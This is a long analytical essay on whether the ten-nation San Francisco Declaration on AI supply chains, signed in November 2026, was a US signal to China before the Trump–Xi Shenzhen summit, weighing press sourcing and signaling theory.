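# The San Francisco Declaration as a US signal to China before the November 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen

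## Pax Silica and the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partner governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, a pledge to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind artificial intelligence. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They signed in San Francisco at the Founders Retreat, a meeting of the US State Department's coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica. Four days later President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, with AI on the agenda.

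The date, place and signers come from a State Department press release, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) relays at length. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), written for an Emirati newspaper, lists the same ten countries. The Chinese readout (a government's own published summary of a diplomatic meeting) of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, dates the meeting to Thursday 19 November.

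Some reporters took the signing as a message to Beijing. By then, Washington had spent most of a year recruiting governments into a coalition meant to compete with China. Over the same months, Trump and Xi kept meeting, and relations between their countries grew calmer.

### Who controls what in the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is everything it takes to build and run AI. Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the State Department lists its parts as critical minerals, energy, advanced manufacturing, semiconductors, AI infrastructure and logistics. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs who leads the Pax Silica coalition, said that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it".

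The United States and its partners are strongest in chips. Large AI models run on specialised processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, Washington has used export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a licence for them, to limit China's purchases of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

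China is strongest at the mineral end of the supply chain. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in products including magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, used in radar and power chips, and much of its germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared sensors. Beijing began requiring export licences for both in 2023, banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban a year later.

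Each side can therefore hurt the other, but would also do itself some harm. In a joint paper hosted by the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), American participants in an October 2025 dialogue recognised that rare-earth controls affect their country's semiconductor and defence industries. The Chinese participants acknowledged that using such controls in retaliation could reduce China's market share. Both called full decoupling "unbearable".

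A coalition that controlled only the chip part of the supply chain would still be vulnerable on minerals, which is the simplest explanation for why Pax Silica reaches so far beyond chips. Replacing Chinese minerals is slow and expensive, though. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* suggests, for example, that completing a plant in Canada or Australia that might supply gallium to the members could require the US Department of Defense to guarantee purchases for 20 years.

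### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. Governments join by signing the Pax Silica Declaration (the "founding declaration"), which is separate from the San Francisco Declaration. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the founding declaration. Its language is broad. The signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recall Trump's call for economic alliances that promote "trusted technology".

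Accounts disagree on the number of original signatories. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, names seven: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven. Seven is the safer figure for the launch because ITIF lists the countries. The Atlantic Council says more plainly than most that Washington wants a group of governments it trusts to rival China in supplying what AI depends on. It adds that this is not the first attempt. NE Global points out that an older American-led group, the Minerals Security Partnership, was still active when Pax Silica began.

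India was conspicuously absent from Pax Silica at the start, but joined in February 2026 during an international AI summit in New Delhi. Helberg said there that the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He meant a country's reliance on a supplier that might cut it off, and in minerals the obvious supplier is China.

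In June the State Department hosted a second Pax Silica summit. That month the European Commission signed the founding declaration on behalf of the European Union, which it announced on 25 June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Commission presented signing as helping Europe's own "tech sovereignty" and linked it to a new package of European laws, including a second Chips Act. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

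In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean gives a slightly different total of 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two counts match if Taiwan takes part without having signed. Bean also reports complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, two neighbours one would expect it to include. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

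Around the June summit, 35 governments put their names to another text, the AI Opportunity Statement. A government can sign it without joining the coalition. ITIF describes its aims as wider access to AI, encouragement for developing and deploying it, and better digital infrastructure. These are things a country might want whatever its view of China, so the figure of 35 is a poor measure of how many governments Washington had lined up on supply-chain security. By mid-November 2026 there were three texts in circulation:

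| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Joining the coalition; shared principles on supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Access to AI, its deployment, digital infrastructure |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure |

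The ten San Francisco signatories are the seven from ITIF's launch list plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union, which had joined in June, did not sign.

### The trade truce

In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade-war truce in Busan, South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients to the United States and to "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. In return, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, Washington kept its higher tariffs on Chinese goods suspended until 10 November 2026, held off on new measures against China's shipbuilding and logistics industries, and delayed until the same date a rule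 extending export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. This delay matters because, without the rule, a blacklisted company may still be able to buy through a subsidiary.

"Eliminate" was too strong a word. A year later, China still described its side of the bargain as a suspension, and Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that it had renewed the pause for only two more months. Beijing can let the pause lapse, so it kept its leverage over minerals despite the truce. Washington also kept its leverage over chips.

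On 23 September 2026, after meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce, to 10 January 2027. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said the two had met to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal", but he did not promise one by January. He also said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

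On 9 November, a day before the old deadline, China took the formal steps to extend the trade truce (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). According to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026), an additional 24 percent duty on American goods stays suspended and a 10 percent duty stays in force. China also kept on hold its special port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign firms. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Washington also renewed its suspensions, including the one on the affiliates rule.

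About a week before the signing in San Francisco, the US government extended a concession on export controls. Anyone who reads the declaration as pressure on China has to explain that concession.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 during Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May (Financial News, *U.S.-China Fact Sheet*, 2026). It was the first visit by an American president since 2017. The main session, in Beijing, lasted two and a quarter hours, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September.

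The White House's account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mainly covers commerce and does not mention AI. The leaders created a Board of Trade, to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year. It also agreed to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and its restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment.

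On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to open talks on it between their governments. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, published his remarks.

Such talks had a discouraging precedent. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first government dialogue on AI, but the channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. Later in 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

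Expectations for the new round were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters that the two sides might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, but were "unlikely to solve any major problems", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent led the US side and, in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, focused on setting up a line of communication for AI incidents.

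Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump held their summit on the 24th. Both governments then published lists of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese one. The two lists match in substance on AI. The two countries set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

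The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly in wording. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", its new term for AI, and said China had agreed to use the term too, but the Chinese list uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese list puts it "in" November. The Korea Times thought the American phrase probably referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, ChinaTechNews.com had reported that Bessent was discussing a further AI meeting there in November.

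News reports called the incident channel an AI safety channel. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it was meant to help defuse serious incidents, and that some people compared it to the "red telephone," the Cold War crisis line between Washington and Moscow. That comparison is somewhat generous, since Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be grave enough to use the channel for, or what either government would have to tell the other. As of September, the two countries had agreed to build the channel but had not yet set the rules for using it.

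The summit's other results were modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The White House could say only that the two countries were still working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", four months after China had promised to address the shortages. The rivalry over AI also continued, and Berkowitz notes that Trump had described beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race.

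### The road to Shenzhen

Both governments had expected the November meeting. China was the 2026 host of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies whose leaders meet once a year, and the United States was due to host the G20 summit of large economies. In May the two governments had promised to support each other as hosts. During the September visit, Trump and Xi confirmed that they would meet at both summits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

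The APEC leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Trump met Xi on the second day, for the third time that year. Five of the ten San Francisco signatories belong to APEC: the United States, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They had signed the declaration three days before the summit opened, when the trade truce had eight weeks left.

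## What reporters claimed and how the claim can be tested

Most readers learned secondhand of the claim that the declaration was a message to Beijing. The Financial Times reported the agreement on 15 November, drawing on an interview with Helberg, and other outlets were retelling its story within hours. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) was online by 22:38 UTC that day. It is a one-sentence item about nine governments safeguarding AI technologies and supply networks "exposed to China-related risks", and it leaves out the Trump–Xi meeting.

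About two hours later, South Korea's Herald Business mentioned the meeting in a headline. The report, Seo (2026), *美·韓·日 등 9개국, 中 견제 AI 공급망 공동 방어…*, describes nine countries as joining hands against China "ahead of" the Trump–Xi talks. Seo writes that an American-led front to hold back Chinese technology appeared to be widening as the summit approached, and suggests a possible motive. Washington had accused China of not keeping to the trade truce, wanted it to sell more rare earths to the United States and allies such as Japan, and was working with those allies to reduce their future reliance on China. On this account, the declaration looks like leverage in a negotiation over minerals. The account is coherent, but Seo does not attribute any part of the link between the signing and the summit to an official.

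Eight minutes after Seo's article appeared, the South Korean site inews24 published Park (2026), *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*. Park notes that the signing came before the summit and adds that it "is interpreted as" the United States bringing in its allies and reaffirming its will to check China's influence over the AI supply chain. Park does not say who interprets it that way and cites no official or analyst, so the sentence is best read as the reporter's own inference.

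The Korean reporters Seo and Park quote only one official by name, Helberg. He says the know-how, machines and ports behind a chip may all be in different countries, and he calls the declaration historic because the partners agreed to treat securing them as a shared responsibility. He mentions neither China nor Shenzhen, and the reporters cite no unnamed official for the link to the summit. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, an Indian retelling of the same interview, carries the same remarks.

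The claim rests on two public facts, the dates and the subject matter, and not on inside knowledge, so anyone can weigh those facts as well as the reporters could. The inference may still be right. Governments seldom announce that they have timed something to put pressure on a guest or a host, and a reporter who follows both stories may see a connection that nobody has spelled out.

Maxwell (2026) relied on Bloomberg for *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist. The article describes the pact as securing the AI supply chain "against China". It mentions the Shenzhen meeting only as background, after Washington's worries about Chinese access to Nvidia's best chips and the recent revelations that Chinese intelligence had targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Given that week's news, the declaration could be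 read in at least two ways, as a bargaining move before the Shenzhen meeting or as a response to leaks in the Nvidia affair.

### How many sources there are

A search for the story on 16 November would have found a dozen articles that seemed to agree, many of which relied on one source, the Financial Times. Besides the four outlets already named as following it, Choi (2026), in *美·동맹국, 대중국 AI 공급망 보호 '샌프란시스코 선언' 서명…한국도 참여*, and Song (2026), in *美, 韓·日 등 9개 동맹국과 中 견제할 AI 공급망 보호 협정 체결*, cite it for the news.

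The State Department's release lists ten governments as signatories. Seo, Park and Open Magazine all name the same nine, leaving out Singapore, and EconoTimes also counts nine (the United States and eight partners). The simplest explanation is that all four copied their list from the Financial Times, whose report may have gone out before Singapore's signature was public. Outlets that had also seen the official release counted ten. One of these is the Shanghai news site Guancha, whose article appeared on ifeng as *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Guancha cites both the newspaper and the State Department and, in its own voice, describes the American effort as aimed at China.

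Headlines elsewhere varied, apparently with the readership. Edaily told South Koreans in *韓, 美 주도 AI 핵심기술 공동 보호 동참…中 공급망 영향력 견제* (2026) that their country was helping to check China's influence over supply chains. Deccan Chronicle ran a story from the news agency PTI under the headline *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and mentioned China in the subheading, which places the pact "amid competition with China". The Japanese site Nippon.com's headline, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), doesn't mention China, and the headline of Combs's article for Emirati readers was about safeguarding sensitive technology. Headlines are weak evidence because editors often write them in a hurry, but these suggest that newsrooms disagreed about whether China was the main story in the ten-country declaration.

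The articles that follow the Financial Times should therefore count as one source in weighing the claim. Maxwell's report, which draws on Bloomberg, adds some independent support for the view that the pact concerns China. The press evidence linking the pact to the summit consists of two Korean reporters' inferences and frequent use of the phrase "ahead of", which gives the order of the two events without establishing a causal link.

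### Three claims in one

"Washington signed the declaration as a signal to China before the summit" sounds like one statement. It contains three, and they need different evidence:

1. The declaration is aimed at China.
2. Washington chose the date for the summit's sake.
3. Beijing learned something new from it.

A pact can be "aimed at" China in the sense that it is directed against Chinese control of minerals, or against the theft of chip designs, without being addressed to the Chinese government. Most of the press evidence supports this first reading. ifeng, for example, relays the Financial Times' description of the agreement as the latest attempt to reduce dependence on supply-chain links that China controls, especially rare earths. A signal, in the sense used here, is an act meant to change what another party believes about the sender's intentions. The declaration is a signal only if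 its makers also wanted Beijing to draw a conclusion from it.

The State Department's fact sheet on Pax Silica, which Asia Times quotes, calls the coalition a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others". A picture caption in the same article says that the initiative has China in its sights. Both can be true, because a group can try to depend less on China without trying to cut China off from everyone else. A government that is about to negotiate with Beijing also has good reason to emphasize the less confrontational aim. The fact sheet should therefore lower confidence only a little in the claim that the coalition is aimed at China, since the State Department would have written much the same thing whether or not the claim was true.

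The gap of only four days between the signing and the summit makes the claim attractive, but it is weaker evidence because the two governments were in contact so often in 2026. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, with rounds of trade talks in between, so a Pax Silica event in almost any month would have fallen shortly before or after some US–China contact. The timing would be stronger evidence if someone in Washington had moved the signing, or had at least known the summit date when scheduling it.

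Reporters gave the least scrutiny to the claim that Beijing learned anything from the declaration. Park's own wording counts against it, because to "reaffirm" a will to check China is to repeat it. Eleven months earlier, The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025) had already said of the founding declaration that Washington "seeks to counter China's growing heft" in AI and critical minerals. The Chinese foreign ministry could therefore have known this in December 2025.

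Most combinations of the three claims are possible. Washington might have written the declaration with China in mind but signed it in mid-November because the venue was available then. It might have chosen the date with the summit in mind, but to assure partners such as Tokyo and Seoul that Trump would not trade away their interests in Shenzhen. Or the date might have been a coincidence, and Beijing might still have learned something, for example by seeing India or the Gulf states sign the declaration. Proving the first claim therefore does not prove the other two.

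### Signals, indices and cheap talk

The first two claims are historical and can be settled with drafts, calendars and witnesses. The third needs some theory, because it depends on what a sensible observer in Beijing could conclude from the signing. Political scientists and economists have studied this kind of inference since around 1970.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note or a toast at a banquet. It does not prove that the sender is sincere, because an insincere government can send it too. An index is a statement or action that the receiver believes is tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions, and so would be hard to fake. Intercepted private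 messages are an example, since the senders did not write them for the eavesdropper. Jervis warned that indices do not stay reliable for ever, because a government that realises which behaviour its rival is watching can start to stage it.

A signed declaration is clearly a signal in Jervis's sense. The indices are actions such as granting or refusing export licences and spending money on mines. Washington had just renewed its suspension of the affiliates rule that month, an index that pointed in the opposite direction from the declaration.

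Three years later, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can be convincing even though anyone is free to perform it. The paper considers employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. In its simplest example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one 2. An amount of education, y, costs the less able worker y and the able worker half as much. The employer offers to pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able worker will not get that much education if y* is greater than 1, because the extra pay of 1 would not cover the cost. The able worker will if y* is below 2, because the cost, y*/2, is then less than the extra pay. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if education teaches them nothing useful. The sorting depends on the difference in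 cost, so a diploma that cost everyone the same would not sort them, however expensive it was.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, is the founding paper on what economists now call cheap talk. In its model, a sender knows something that the receiver does not and can say anything without penalty. The sender's messages can still convey information, but only in broad categories, which get broader as the two parties' interests diverge.

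In their standard example, applied to this case, the hardness of Washington's real position lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Beijing wants its policy to match the true value. Washington wants Beijing to act as though the value were higher by some fixed amount b. If b is 0.1, the most Beijing can learn from statements alone is whether the true value is above or below 0.3. Beijing can infer only "above 0.3" from either "very hard" or "extremely hard", because Washington would always be tempted to claim the next grade up. If b is 0.25 or more, Beijing can learn nothing from Washington's statements on the subject and should ignore them.

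This explains why words alone may suffice for some of the business between the two governments but not for the rest. Each side would like the other to answer when an AI system causes a serious accident, so a statement about how the channel will work can be informative even with no action to back it up. Their interests diverge sharply over how much pressure Washington is prepared to keep up, and nearly any American government about to meet Xi would like to seem resolute.

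James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their resolve believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they back down. A public promise works this way if voters, legislators or allies will punish a leader who breaks it. Leaders can also sink costs by doing something expensive that they can't recoup whatever happens next, such as moving troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war because a leader who has promised too publicly may be unable to retreat. Leaders in the model never bluff with either method, and send either a fully convincing signal or none.

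Signing the San Francisco Declaration would tie Washington's hands if the nine partners or Congress could punish it for striking a softer bargain with Beijing later. It would sink costs if Washington had to give up something by signing, perhaps money for joint projects or some Chinese goodwill in Shenzhen. Signing might do neither, in which case Crawford and Sobel's model would apply to the declaration.

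### The condition, with invented numbers

Spence's reasoning can be carried over to governments by imagining two kinds. A firm government will go on restricting China's access to AI technology even if that costs it a trade deal. A soft government would give up the restrictions for a good enough deal, but would prefer Beijing not to know this. Let B be the benefit of being believed firm, and let $c_F$ and $c_S$ be the costs of signing to a firm and a soft government. A firm government signs if its cost is below the benefit. A soft one stays away if its cost is above the benefit. Signing therefore tells the two apart when

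$$c_F < B < c_S$$

All the figures that follow are invented, to show how the condition behaves. They are not estimates of anything in 2026.

Suppose a government gains 10 from being believed, but a firm government loses 4 by signing and a soft one loses 12. The firm government has a net gain of 6, so it signs. The soft one would have a net loss of 2, so it abstains, and a Chinese analyst who sees a signature can conclude that the government is firm. If both kinds instead lost 2 by signing, both would have a net gain of 8 and sign, and the analyst could not tell from a signature which kind of government it was. The same is true of any equal loss below 10. Even if each lost 9, both would still sign, and the analyst would learn nothing about which was firm.

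If a soft government had more to lose by signing than a firm one, the most likely reason is the risk to the talks. A soft government, by definition, wants the deal more, so it loses more if an irritated Beijing becomes less interested. The date therefore matters for the third claim as well as the second. Signing four days before a summit puts more at risk than signing in a quiet month, and a soft government could easily have found a reason to hold the ceremony in December. But all of this depends on Washington having expected Beijing to mind. If American officials thought the Chinese would issue a routine complaint and carry on, signing just before the summit would have seemed little riskier to them than signing at any other time.

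Real governments do not sort themselves so neatly, and a more realistic analyst would think in probabilities. Let p be Beijing's belief, before the signing, that Washington is firm. Let f be the share of firm governments that would sign in these circumstances and s the share of soft ones. By Bayes' rule, the belief after the signing is

$$\frac{p f}{p f + (1-p) s}$$

| Belief before | Firm governments that sign | Soft governments that sign | Belief after |
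|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 80% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 30% | 0.96 |

The top two rows differ only in how likely a soft government is to sign. If that chance is 30%, the signature raises Beijing's estimate that the government is firm from 50% to 75%. If it is 80%, the estimate barely changes. Both rows assume the same chance that a firm government signs, which is what commentators usually focus on ("of course they signed, they are serious about China").

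In the last row, soft governments are again reluctant to sign, but a signature barely changes Beijing's belief because Beijing was already nearly sure. China would probably be in this position if it had been following the press since December 2025. With the figures in this row, a failure to sign would have cut Beijing's belief from 0.90 to about 0.56, a far larger change than signing could produce. It is possible, then, that the partners and Beijing learned little from the ceremony but would have read a great deal into its cancellation.

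The formula can also account for other explanations of the signing. Washington may have wanted the declaration to please its partners, to help American companies sell abroad, or to give a conference something to announce. Each of these motives is compatible with a wish to send Beijing a message, but each also gives a soft government a reason to sign. That raises s towards the row in which the signature means almost nothing. A sceptic therefore only has to show that a government keen on a deal would probably have signed the same text in the same week, even if Washington also had China in mind.

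Two imaginary governments are a limited model of a real one. The model has a single sender with settled intentions, whereas the State Department runs Pax Silica and the Treasury Secretary led the talks with China. Beijing may see a signature as evidence about Helberg's department and suspend judgement on the president. The model also covers only uncertainty about firmness. China might have had no doubt about American intentions and still have wanted to know how many other governments would go along with them, and the list of names could be more informative about that than the text.

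### What to ask of the evidence

Each question below bears on one of the three claims, or on how readily a soft government would have signed.

- When did Washington fix the date of the Founders Retreat, and what did it know about Shenzhen at the time? If planning for the retreat began before anyone had a date for the summit, the second claim is in trouble unless somebody later moved the ceremony.
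- What does the text oblige anyone to do, and what would it cost to ignore? ifeng reports that the declaration creates neither a common list of controlled technologies nor legally binding joint export limits on China. If that is right, any cost must come from somewhere other than the obligations themselves. Whether the text names China matters too, though mostly for the first claim.
- Whose project was it? A text that the president and his negotiators had pushed for would be better evidence of American policy as a whole than the work of one under secretary. It also matters whether the rest of the government was tightening or loosening controls on China in the same days, since these decisions are closer to Jervis's indices.
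- Why did the partners sign, and why did others hold back? A government that trades heavily with China and signs regardless has perhaps accepted a real cost. One that signs for access to American chips has been paid, and its signature reveals less about its view of China. Refusals would help to show whether anyone thought signing was expensive.
- How did Beijing respond? Its foreign ministry commented on 16 November, but a public complaint is itself a signal, and China might issue one whether or not it had learned anything. A change in what China offered or withheld in Shenzhen would be harder to stage, provided that the September talks and the expiring trade truce do not explain it just as well.

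## Whether the summit explains the date of the signing

The signing, the Shenzhen talks and several other events fell within eleven days. The last column of the table shows how early anyone planning around each event could have known its date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Date known since |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | China formally extends the trade truce | 23 September, when Bessent announced the extension |
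| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | The same day |
| Sunday 15 November | Ten governments sign at the Founders Retreat; the State Department dates its release the same day | Unclear |
| Monday 16 November | China's Foreign Ministry comments for the first time | Not planned ahead |
| By 18 November | New US chip restrictions | Unclear |
| Wednesday 18 November | The APEC leaders' meeting opens; Trump lands in Shenzhen | November 2025 for the month and city |
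| Thursday 19 November | Trump and Xi hold talks | 24 September, when they confirmed they would meet at APEC |

The State Department's release is dated the day of the signing, although Targeted News Service, which redistributes government announcements, did not send it out until the 17th. The spokesperson Mao Ning gave the Chinese comment at a regular briefing, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a news item that an AI program compiled from other outlets' data. Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) reports Trump's arrival and lists the chip restrictions among the problems he faces on the trip. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) puts the talks on the Thursday.

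The hour of the announcement is weak evidence that the signing was timed for the summit, because news of any Sunday afternoon ceremony in California reaches China on Monday morning. The story was circulating by 06:38 on Monday, Beijing time, so Chinese officials had it at the start of the summit week. An American who wanted them to notice might well have picked that hour.

### What Washington knew when it planned the retreat

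If Helberg's office chose 15 November for the retreat before the summit had a date, the retreat could not have been a response to the summit, but someone could still have added a signing ceremony later.

Xi announced in Lima in November 2024 that China would host APEC in 2026. On 1 November 2025, as that year's meeting in South Korea closed, he said the 2026 meeting would be in Shenzhen in November. Pax Silica was created six weeks later, so anyone planning a Pax Silica event could have known about the Shenzhen meeting. The claim about timing therefore can't be refuted in the simplest way, which would be to show that the planners could not have known.

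Washington could not yet be sure that Trump would go to Shenzhen and meet Xi. A meeting looked likely from May, but the leaders confirmed it only during the September visit. That left 52 days until the signing, which was plenty of time to invite nine governments to a retreat but little time to negotiate a new text with them.

Much less is public about the retreat. The State Department's release, as Times of Oman relays it, says that Helberg convened it but not when he sent the invitations or whether the date ever changed. The newspapers that covered the signing did not report those details either.

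The date of the signing was probably more fixed than the list of signatories, though the evidence is indirect. Singapore may have signed late, since it is missing from the first newspaper lists. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were likely to sign within days, according to Maxwell, and 金融界 adds the European Commission. If Washington had been free to pick the day, it could have waited until the end of the week and announced fourteen signatures instead of ten, but it went ahead on the Sunday. Either the retreat, which had already brought the delegations to San Francisco, or a wish to finish before Thursday would be enough to explain this.

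The choice of signatories supports the retreat as the explanation for the date. The ten are the first ten governments that signed the founding declaration. Sweden, which signed it next, in March, was among those still expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration. Choosing the earliest members suits an event called the Founders Retreat. It would be an odd way to show strength to Beijing, since Germany and the European Union would have made the group more impressive.

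### Four explanations of the date

The date of the signing has at least three possible explanations other than deliberate pressure on Beijing. The coalition's first anniversary was approaching, the autumn calendar was crowded, and some officials may have wanted to settle the text before a summit bargain could weaken it.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What has come to light |
|---|---|---|
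| Pressure on Beijing | A moved date, invitations sent after 24 September, or officials linking the two events | None of these |
| First anniversary | A date near 12 December; mentions of the first year | A mention of the first year, but a date 27 days early |
| Crowded calendar | Few other free dates; visitors already travelling | Few free dates, and a technology conference that week |
| Fear of dilution | Haste; a dispute inside the administration | Some sign of both, with other possible causes |

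Washington could have used its briefings that week to link the declaration to the talks, but neither American officials nor Trump mentioned it. According to Stan, the officials told CNBC that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement and that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia. Trump himself said he wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. This silence is only modest evidence against deliberate pressure, because rare earths were central to the trade agreement and the declaration could serve as leverage over them without anyone mentioning it.

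The anniversary of Pax Silica's launch explains why the coalition might want something to show in late autumn. Times of Oman describes Pax Silica as entering a new phase "less than a year after its launch", and quotes the State Department saying that the declaration turns shared principles into "a working partnership". The anniversary explains the exact day less well. It fell on Saturday 12 December, just before the G20 summit, so officials may have had to celebrate early, but they did not have to do so four weeks early.

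The calendar explains the choice of 15 November better than the summit does. Three weekends fell between the midterm elections on 3 November and Thanksgiving on the 26th, and the retreat took the middle one. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations held its summit in the Philippines from 15 to 17 November, with Trump attending, and APEC followed immediately. Semafor's *Silicon Valley & The World* (2026), a conference for technology executives and political and business leaders, ran on 17 and 18 November. Its advisory board included the heads of the Qatar Investment Authority and of Mubadala, an Emirati state investor. The conference page still lists Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, which suggests that the organisers had set the dates before he resigned. Some of the people Helberg might have wanted to see therefore had a reason to be in the United States that week, though nothing shows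 that he planned the retreat around the conference.

There were so many summits around that month that almost any event came before one of them, and each newsroom linked the signing to the meeting its own readers cared about. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) reported the ceremony to Indian readers under a headline beginning "Ahead of QUAD" (the group formed by the United States, India, Japan and Australia). The Korean reporters wrote that the signing came ahead of the Trump–Xi summit.

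The fear of dilution is harder to test, and it matters more for the claim that the declaration was a signal. CBS News describes divisions inside Trump's Cabinet over how to deal with advanced American chips reaching China. Officials on the stricter side had reason to worry about what the president might concede in Shenzhen, and a text that nine partners had already signed would be awkward to bargain away. The decision not to wait for the Europeans fits this account. If this account is right, the summit explains the date, but the declaration was aimed at people in Washington rather than Beijing. Evidence that Helberg sent the invitations in October would not distinguish this motive from pressure on China, because both would produce the same date. Only internal correspondence or a frank account from a participant could show which motive was behind the timing.

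One objection to both summit-based explanations is that Washington held no Pax Silica signing before Xi's state visit in September, a grander occasion that offered the same opportunity. However, the text may not have been ready by then.

### How often chance would produce the same gap

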